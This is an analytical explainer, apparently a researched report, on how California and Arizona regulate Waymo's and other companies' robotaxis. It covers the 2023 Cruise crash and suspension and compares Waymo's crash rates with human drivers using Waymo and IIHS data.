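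Regulators at the CPUC approved the plan on August 14, allowing Waymo to charge for rides in the new territory from that day. They had found that Waymo's supplement responded to their questions and that its plan included everything the commission required. Those findings do not establish how often minors still ride alone. The union's complaint was still open on August 3, when a judge asked both sides for more information (CPUC's *Email Ruling Directing Parties to Provide Additional Information* (2026)).

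Waymo used very little of its new territory at first. Its immediate priority was San Diego, and it was still validating its cars in Sacramento, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). It began admitting invited riders in San Diego within three weeks of the approval and opened service there to everyone on October 14. In the Bay Area, the DMV's map had added territory in six more counties, which together have roughly 5,000 square miles of land, but Waymo apparently served none of that territory by the end of October. Moura, the University of California researcher, thought service might reach the East Bay within months and very likely would within a year, according to a Mercury News story that Mass Transit republished.

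### What California changed in 2026

The DMV adopted a full rewrite of its rules on April 28, 2026, after proposing it the year before (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Some provisions took effect at once and others later. The new rules let companies test and deploy heavy trucks for the first time, let police issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law, and let local emergency officials order cars out of an area. They don't change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

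For a company like Zoox or Tesla, the biggest change in California's new rules is probably the mileage requirement. Before it can deploy, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a specialist and another 50,000 without one, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The 50,000-mile requirement is easy for an established operator to meet. Between March 2024 and June 2026, Waymo's Bay Area fleet averaged nearly 100,000 rider-only miles a day, enough to cover the distance in about half a day. The requirement can expose a system that barely works, but the distance is too short to distinguish a safe system from a mediocre one. Human drivers in San Francisco have an estimated one injury crash every 150,000 miles or so, and a robotaxi that crashed twice as often would still have a roughly even chance of driving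 50,000 miles without one.

The other evidence is the safety case, which applicants must now describe comprehensively to the DMV. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. This is the closest California has come to the independent assessment that Koopman wants. How much it adds will depend on whether the DMV sees the thresholds that Waymo keeps private and has staff or consultants who can judge how strict they are.

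The CPUC is also revising its rules, in a rulemaking it numbered R.25-08-013. Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed the first decision in September 2026. In CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), he left the process for approving new territory as it was but changed several rules around it:

- More companies would have to publish where, when and in what conditions they may drive, and update that within one business day of a DMV change. Tesla objected that its operational design domain contains trade secrets.
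- A company already carrying passengers would not need a new 30-day attestation when it expanded. Los Angeles had wanted one for new types of road, such as freeways.
- When the DMV lifts a suspension, CPUC staff could restore the company's passenger authority once it showed that it had fixed the problem. San Francisco's transportation agency and airport wanted the commissioners to make most of those decisions themselves.
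- Companies could offer free driverless pilot rides at airports if the airport consented, and every company serving an airport driverlessly would have to address its particular risks in the safety plan.

The proposal had no legal force until the commissioners voted. They later voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports (Hale, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, 2026), presumably in the vote on this proposal. Baker left the rules on unaccompanied minors for a later decision. San Diego would also have to seek a local say through this rulemaking. However, from 2028 a new state law gives local governments a limited power to fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

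### Arizona asks for a statement

Arizona never created a permit system like this. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09, which directed state agencies to support testing of self-driving cars, provided for pilot programs on university campuses and created an oversight committee.

Ducey dealt with cars that had nobody inside in Executive Order 2018-04, signed on March 1, 2018. Before running one on public roads, a company had to give the Arizona Department of Transportation a written statement that:

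- the vehicle meets federal safety standards, unless federal regulators have exempted it;
- it can obey Arizona's traffic laws;
- it will reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails;
- it meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

In 2021 the legislature wrote this approach into law with House Bill 2813. The company also has to file a law enforcement interaction plan, following a protocol that the state's Department of Public Safety issued in 2018. In the plan, the company explains to police and firefighters how to reach it, how to tell whether a car is driving itself and how to get the car off the road safely. To charge fares, the company needs the same kind of ride-hailing permit as Uber and Lyft. Waymo got its permit in early 2018.

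The four statements resemble California's requirements, since applicants there also certify many things about their own cars. But no Arizona official has to agree that the statements are true before the cars start, and the company doesn't have to submit a map for approval. Waymo's August 2026 expansion in Gilbert and Chandler was essentially its own decision. The 2021 law also stops cities from banning the cars or writing special rules for them. Mesa wants more Waymo service but can't require it, and the city would have little power to limit the service if it wanted less.

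Other landowners still have a say. Waymo needs an airport's consent to pick up passengers at its terminals, and it presumably needed the Salt River Pima–Maricopa Indian Community's agreement before it served tribal land in 2024.

Arizona can still act after something goes wrong. On March 18, 2018, less than three weeks after Ducey signed his second order, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The Uber employee at the wheel wasn't watching the road. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and listed the state transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. Arizona nevertheless kept self-certification when it passed the 2021 law.

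### What Washington controls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, covering equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, much as operators do in Arizona, and NHTSA checks afterwards rather than approving new models in advance. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive.

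Several of the standards assume that a person is driving. Waymo can certify its cars in the ordinary way because they still have steering wheels and pedals. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch without them, so it needs an exemption. NHTSA granted one on July 30, 2026, that allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year to go into commercial service, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

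NHTSA has more power once the cars are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it can open a defect investigation based on those reports or on complaints. If it finds a safety defect, it can force a recall, though companies usually file one themselves first. In October 2025, for example, it began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and in December Waymo filed a recall to change the software. A recall covers the affected cars in every state.

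Federal law stops a state from setting its own vehicle standard where a federal one covers the same aspect of performance. Because there is no federal standard for automated driving, California can require a safety case and Arizona can choose not to. Congress has considered changing this several times. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating how the systems perform, but the Senate never passed it. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced a new version in February 2026. It would require companies to have a safety case, raise the limit on exempt vehicles to 90,000 a year and override state rules on performance. Such a law could weaken the DMV's role in approving new territory, though states would probably keep control over insurance, registration and traffic law.

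### Tesla and Zoox under the two systems

Tesla runs a Bay Area ride service called Robotaxi with a person in the driver's seat. It holds an ordinary charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company needs. The CPUC told ABC7 News that Tesla had no approval to carry passengers in an autonomous vehicle, paid or unpaid, and had not applied for one (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*). In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, said Tesla was "not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026)). Because the service isn't classified as autonomous, Tesla doesn't have to file the safety reports that Waymo and Zoox do. According to CBT News, state records still showed Tesla in 2026 at the earliest stage of the driverless permits, which allows it to test with a specialist.

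To remove the driver in California, Tesla would have to complete the DMV's 50,000-mile steps, describe its safety case and obtain a deployment permit. To charge for rides, it would then need a passenger safety plan and a vote of the CPUC commissioners. In Arizona it would have to file the written statement and the police plan. Arizona gave it a ride-hailing permit in November 2025, within days of its application. Tesla could start charging for driverless rides in Phoenix much sooner than in San Francisco, even if its software drove no better there.

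Zoox is in nearly the opposite position. It has followed California's process as far as driverless testing and free pilot rides, and carries passengers in San Francisco without a driver. But it can't charge them because it has no deployment permits, which its federal exemption doesn't replace. It launched its first paid rides in Las Vegas instead. In Arizona, the exemption would cover the statement about federal standards, and Zoox could certify the rest itself. Oddly, California requires Zoox to disclose more about free rides without a driver than Tesla must disclose about paid rides with one. That makes some sense if Tesla's drivers really are in control, but the same reports from Tesla could help establish how much of the driving its software does.

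### The case for each approach

The practical argument for Arizona's approach is that a state transportation department is unlikely to know more than Waymo about whether Waymo's cars can handle Gilbert. The company has the data, pays for its mistakes and can lose its whole business after one terrible crash, as Uber's self-driving unit nearly did. If robotaxis also crash less than human drivers, every month of delay leaves people in more dangerous cars. Supporters of lighter regulation also argue that a company could hardly operate across a metropolitan area if every city wrote its own rules. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* uses that argument against local control in California, and the commission relied on much the same one when it refused cities a veto.

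The argument is weakest for companies less careful than Waymo. Arizona accepts the same statement from an operator with a long driverless record as from one with none, and it finds out which statements were wrong when there is an incident on the road. The Tempe crash shows that a company's incentives may not be enough to make it careful, even when a death could ruin the company. It doesn't show that the present rules for driverless cars fail, because the crash involved a test car with a person at the wheel.

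California's approval process delays expansion, though by less than the 28 weeks the last approval took, because Waymo has often taken months to use territory after the CPUC cleared it. Waymo had permission for more of the Peninsula in March 2024 and first served Daly City that August. It had permission for San José in May 2025 and opened there in November. Waiting for approval clearly delayed paid service in San Francisco in 2023. It may have delayed service in San Diego by some weeks in 2026, although Waymo was still planning to begin there with its own employees that July. It doesn't seem to have delayed service in Oakland or Napa so far.

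A harder criticism to answer is that California's reviews may not examine what matters most. The CPUC checks a plan for completeness and leaves driving safety to the DMV, whose safety-case rules are too new to judge. Still, the process requires companies to write down their procedures, so outsiders can read them and hold the companies to them. The union's complaint about minors rests partly on promises in Waymo's safety plan, and in Arizona the union would have had no such plan to cite.

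California can also restrict one part of a service without shutting it down, as the DMV did with freeways in November 2026.

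## What did the Cruise suspension in San Francisco change?

In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's entire driverless fleet. Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in the city in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo could. The suspension took Waymo's main rival off the streets but changed California's approval process less than one might expect.

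### The vote of August 10, 2023

By the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo could run driverless cars throughout San Francisco at any hour, as long as the rides were free. Cruise could also charge for rides, but only in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC, 2023). Both companies wanted to charge everywhere, around the clock. The commissioners voted three to one to allow this, after two postponements and more than six hours of public comment. Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023).

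City officials had collected reports of problems with driverless cars for more than a year. Between late May and December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by the cars, most of them Cruise's. By June 2023 the city had logged almost 600 incidents, and the number had risen steeply since March, according to the city's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023). By early August, firefighters had written 55 reports, which described cars blocking fire stations, driving into emergency scenes and, in at least one case, running over a hose in use at a fire.

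Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that a fire can double in size in a minute. Her deputy, Darius Luttropp, said that crews had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through a car window, and that most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Cruise said it had sent people to collect a car 177 times, and that they took 14 minutes on average. The city thought these figures understated the problem, because Cruise could often move a stalled car without sending anyone.

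The city wanted the commission to set performance measures and publish the results for 30 days before each expansion. In the meantime, the city wanted to keep paid service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

Commission staff agreed that the incidents were hazardous but recommended approval anyway, for reasons given in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The DMV was responsible for driving safety and had approved operation in the whole city. The commission's own 2020 rules required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan but set no minimum performance standard. Staff also called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the result. But the commission had never required companies to report unplanned stops, so the city's log was probably the best record anyone outside the companies had.

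The staff's argument was stronger on injuries. Based on four injury collisions in an estimated 790,000 miles, the city had concluded that Cruise's rate was much higher than that of average human drivers. Staff objected that the sample was tiny and that the city had used a national average, which mixes city streets with rural roads. A safety driver was in the car in three of the four collisions, and the Cruise car was hit from behind in three of the four. Cruise's rate, about five per million miles, is below Waymo's later estimate of 6.71 for human drivers in San Francisco, but four collisions were too few to show that Cruise was safe either. Staff nevertheless credited Cruise with a good safety record and wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. But their own appendix describes a June 2022 crash between a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota, after which people from both vehicles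 received medical treatment.

Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in their potential to make roads safer. He had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 to 2021 and did not intend to recuse himself, according to Mission Local's *SF cops firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023).

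The day after the vote, stalled Cruise cars caused a series of traffic jams, Cities Today reported. On August 17 a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire department vehicle with its lights and sirens on, and the two collided. The crash injured a passenger, and Cruise halved its fleet. In September the city asked the commission to reconsider, and it later went to court.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

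Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the October crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports but redacted parts of Exponent's. Both firms relied heavily on what Cruise gave them.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side for a green light to cross Market Street. As they drove across, a woman stepped into the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

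| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car is in the next lane, traveling at about 18 mph. |
| 1.2 before | She comes off the Nissan's roof. |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
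| 1.8 after | The car stops, then almost at once starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| 5.8 after | The software detects a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and begins an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest about 20 feet farther on, after reaching 7.7 mph. |

The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters lifted the car to free the woman, who had multiple traumatic injuries.

The Cruise software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths showed a possible collision. But it didn't account for what might happen to her after a collision, and the car sped up slightly. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to react to something unexpected at night and then more than a second to stop.

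A computer can react faster than that. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had ordered full braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that point. Exponent is more cautious in its summary, where it states that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Based on Exponent's numbers, though, a system that braked hard as soon as someone was hit in the next lane would probably have stopped in time.

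The dragging is harder to excuse. After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response based partly on which part of the car was hit. Just before this collision, the lidar units it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

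The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person. It finally stopped the car because dragging her had disturbed the rotation of a rear wheel.

Exponent found no broken sensor or computer. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's software moved the car to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic, which is normally the safe thing to do after a failure, but in this case it would have been safest to stay put.

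### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's engineers worked out what had happened within hours. One posted about the car's further movement at 3:45 a.m., and a link to the full 45-second video went up at 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed any officials that day. But its executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for hitting the woman first.

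Cruise planned to play the full video in the briefings and wait for questions. In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection apparently froze or blanked the picture, and nobody from Cruise described the part the officials had missed. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials met Cruise that afternoon and saw the whole video. They had it replayed up to half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. They were the only officials to raise the dragging in a briefing that day, and they came from some of the agencies whose reports the CPUC had set aside in August.

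Cruise showed reporters a clip that ended before its car reached the pedestrian, and kept showing it after it had the full video. It sent NHTSA the full video the afternoon after the crash, but its written crash report and the follow-up it filed ten days after the crash both left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for those reports. A Cruise employee also phoned a CPUC analyst and didn't mention the dragging. The employee remembered offering to show the analyst the video, but the analyst swore that the employee had not.

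The DMV suspended Cruise on October 24, which was 22 days after the crash and 75 days after the CPUC's vote. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending the deployment permit. The first is that the cars were not safe for the public, because pulling over had increased the risk of injury and might have made the woman's injuries worse. The second is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the rest from another government agency.

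The DMV also suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit because it judged that Cruise's conduct posed an unreasonable risk to the public. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a specialist at the wheel, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Under the CPUC's rules, suspension of the deployment permit automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry paying passengers.

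Quinn Emanuel concluded the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators, and they couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. They also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

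In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission undercuts Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about the written report, though it doesn't settle what happened in the DMV meeting.

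### The penalties and the end of Cruise

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it cooperated, set up a safety compliance program and reported on it every year. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The CPUC case ended in a $112,500 penalty, after Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which mattered far less to a GM subsidiary than losing its permits.

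Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every market, including Phoenix, where it apparently had no order to stop. It also recalled the software in 950 cars. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

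GM kept funding Cruise's robotaxis for another year after the suspension. It stopped on December 10, 2024, because expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, S&P Global reported. It moved Cruise's work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. The crash probably contributed indirectly, because while Cruise had no driverless service in San Francisco, Waymo opened its own to everyone there and extended it beyond the city.

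### What can be traced to the case

The clearest technical consequence was the recall, for which Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car still after the October 2 crash. Cruise promised to install it before going driverless again. The crash gives reviewers a reason to test what a robotaxi does after it hits someone, including when its sensors have lost track of the person.

The case showed that regulators could punish a lack of candor under existing rules. It led directly to the compliance program, and Cruise also promised the CPUC better data on collisions and minimal risk conditions in its settlement offer. Those commitments bound only Cruise and meant little once GM closed the robotaxi business.

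California's process for approving expansion changed least. The CPUC began work on new data requirements in May 2023, before the vote and the crash, so the crash cannot have prompted that work. A little over four months after the suspension, CPUC staff approved Waymo's next expansion over local objections. In 2026 they were still rejecting protests with much the same reasoning they had used against San Francisco.

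The DMV's 2026 rules on police notices and emergency orders address complaints that San Francisco's firefighters were making two months before the crash. If the events of 2023 influenced the rules, the city's complaints probably mattered more than the dragging.

### A rogue company or weak oversight?

One reason to treat Cruise as an outlier is that Waymo kept driving in the same city under the same two agencies. A TechYes commentary, *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023), called the suspension "a line item veto, not a blanket AV policy." Most of the stalled cars that San Francisco counted in 2022 were Cruise's. Quinn Emanuel's report also described disarray at Cruise, with more than 200 people passing through an online "war room" and nobody in charge. But Luu, a software engineer who wrote notes on the report, argued that such conduct was normal for technology companies.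 If he is right, another operator could do the same under similar pressure.

In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu faulted regulators' oversight. He said the city had asked the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements before they expanded, and he again called on it to reverse the August approvals.

A different vote in August might not have prevented the crash, however. Cruise already had permission to run driverless cars at Fifth and Market at that hour, provided it charged no fares, and the car that hit the woman was empty. The criticism that regulators lacked information is more convincing. The CPUC let the service grow without data on how often the cars stalled, and the DMV depended on Cruise's own account of the crash until another agency told it about the dragging. The DMV did not receive the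 full video until October 13, and for the ten days before that, Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco with the same software.

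## Do the cars crash less than human drivers in the two cities?

Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in both Phoenix and San Francisco, according to both Waymo's researchers and outside ones. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 90 percent, while the main independent study found 35 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. Most of the difference comes from which crashes the researchers counted and which human drivers they used for comparison.

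The evidence is much better than in 2023, when San Francisco could judge Cruise only by four collisions and a national average. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 174.5 million rider-only miles in the two markets and had been in about 107 crashes with a reported injury.

### Matching robotaxi crashes with human ones

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The hard part of comparing robotaxis with human drivers is making sure that both rates count the same kind of crash and cover the same kind of driving.

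The robotaxi crash data come from reports to NHTSA. Under its Standing General Order of 2021, a company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and one reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Since then, they have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or happened because the robotaxi struck something. Police records don't filter crashes that way, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones. Companies must still report injuries and airbag deployments, so researchers can track those over the whole period.

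Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside its car reports being hurt, whoever was at fault. In one case a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo car. The collision with the car hurt nobody, but Waymo included it because databases of human drivers' crashes would have. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data also omit human-driven cars that weren't touched. If a robotaxi stopped badly and caused two other cars to collide, the crash would not appear in these figures.

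To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo requests police reports and includes a crash if an officer recorded someone as killed or incapacitated. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown, so recent counts could rise.

The human benchmark combines police crash records with official estimates of miles driven. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in the counties it serves and leaves out freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47 percent. This correction is a national average, though, and the share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavorable to its cars.

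A fair comparison with a robotaxi fleet also has to use the number of crashed human-driven vehicles per mile, rather than the number of crashes, because one crash can involve several vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits another car has done as badly as those two drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

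### Weighting the benchmark by place and time

Robotaxis do a larger share of their driving downtown than residents do, because that is where customers more often want to go. In a hypothetical city where human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, residents who do a quarter of their driving downtown have an overall rate of three. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of five, which is what human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. If the fleet has 2.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 17 percent below the citywide average but 50 percent below the rate for human drivers on the streets it uses.

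Since October 2024, Waymo has divided each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. On data through July 2024, this raised the human injury rate by 29 percent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. If the effect is still about that size, Waymo's current 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 77 percent without the weighting.

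Human crash rates also vary by time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, added Inrix traffic data to Waymo's method and found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, depending on the type of crash and the day. Over 127 million Waymo miles, adjusting for both place and time made the human benchmark 1.41 to 1.71 times as high as the unadjusted one. Against the adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 88 percent), the same reduction Waymo gets when it adjusts for place alone.

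Both adjustments improve Waymo's results, and Waymo's researchers designed them. But the reasoning is sound, and the company publishes its miles and the human crash counts for every cell so others can redo the location adjustment.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026, or about 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

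Those results match Waymo's published rates of 3.77 and 0.67, apart from small rounding differences. Using the unrounded reduction of 82.12 percent gives counts of 1,024 and 183. The rates and miles for the five separate cities also give a total of 183.

The same arithmetic gives the crash counts below. The last column shows 95 percent intervals calculated from each count, with the human rate treated as exact.

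| Area and outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, any injury | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| Phoenix, airbag deployed | 28 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77% | 67–85% |
| Phoenix, serious injury or death | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% | 41–100% |
| San Francisco, any injury | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
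| San Francisco, airbag deployed | 26 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 84% | 76–89% |
| San Francisco, serious injury or death | 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 94% | 78–99% |
| All five cities, any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| All five cities, serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The serious-injury result for Phoenix is the least certain. Waymo had one such crash, while human drivers would have had nine or ten over the same distance. This is encouraging, but the true reduction could lie anywhere in a wide range.

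Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in the two cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. That difference in the human rate explains almost all of the larger reduction in San Francisco. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for error in the human rate, and in San Francisco an error in the human rate is the more serious concern.

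Waymo's overall result has changed little as the fleet has grown. A peer-reviewed paper by its researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found 79 percent fewer. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82 percent after 170 million miles and again after 220 million. Running totals can hide a recent decline, but about 50 million of those miles came in the latest quarter, so a reduction of only 70 percent in that quarter would have lowered the overall figure to about 80 percent.

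### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published the most thorough outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that operators had filed with NHTSA for crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, because a company and its contractor both have to report the same crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

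Waymo raises the human crash figures to account for crashes that drivers don't report. The IIHS researchers instead excluded robotaxi crashes that people normally wouldn't report. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company's fame. They always kept a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they kept the crashes they coded as "maybe," which raises the robotaxis' crash count.

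Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver. The researchers divided those 64 crashes by Waymo's published mileage. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Difference, injury crashes only |
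|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | No Waymo injury crashes |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes. The overall reduction is 68 percent, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. The San Francisco reduction of 35 percent is uncertain even if the method is sound, because it is based on 25 crashes and its interval is 4 to 58 percent.

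Cyclists were the only group for whom Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, by 19 percent. Waymo had only three such crashes, and operators have to report even trivial contact with a cyclist. In Waymo's later and much larger data, its cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 65.

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This supports Waymo's statement to Claims Journal that the study validated its own earlier finding of 79 percent fewer (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The result is less clear for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco.

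### Why the San Francisco gap looks smaller

The kind of crash counted explains much of the difference between the two cities. In the IIHS figures, human drivers had about 1.1 police-reported crashes without injuries per million miles in San Francisco, against 3.3 in Phoenix. San Francisco drivers are unlikely to have only a third as many minor collisions as Phoenix drivers. Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000, which may explain some of the difference. But Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and twice the rate. Waymo's researchers have argued that California police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent police reporting.

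The IIHS method may be biased against Waymo in San Francisco. The researchers included any Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, but San Franciscans apparently report fewer crashes than that standard assumes. Waymo had about 1.2 crashes without a known injury per million miles there, slightly more than human drivers. Its whole advantage in the city came from injury crashes.

IIHS also used a much larger area for its human benchmark. Its San Francisco region includes Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo drove almost entirely within the city during those years. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco would be about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the IIHS rate of 1.3. The choice between a city and a regional benchmark matters much more there than in Phoenix, where the same calculation gives 1.3 for both.

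The years seem to matter less. Most of the San Francisco miles in the IIHS data come from 2024, and the reduction in that year alone was 31 percent.

For most of the period IIHS covered, the better benchmark for human drivers is probably close to Waymo's, which is based on the streets where the cars drove. Waymo counts every alleged injury, so its own figure for its cars is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the IIHS figure of 0.31. Even when that higher figure is compared with the lower IIHS rate for human drivers, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo has 47 percent fewer injury crashes. This is about the least favorable comparison for the company that the published figures allow. For San Francisco, a reduction of between one half and nine tenths is a safer summary than either headline number.

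### What crash types can show without mileage

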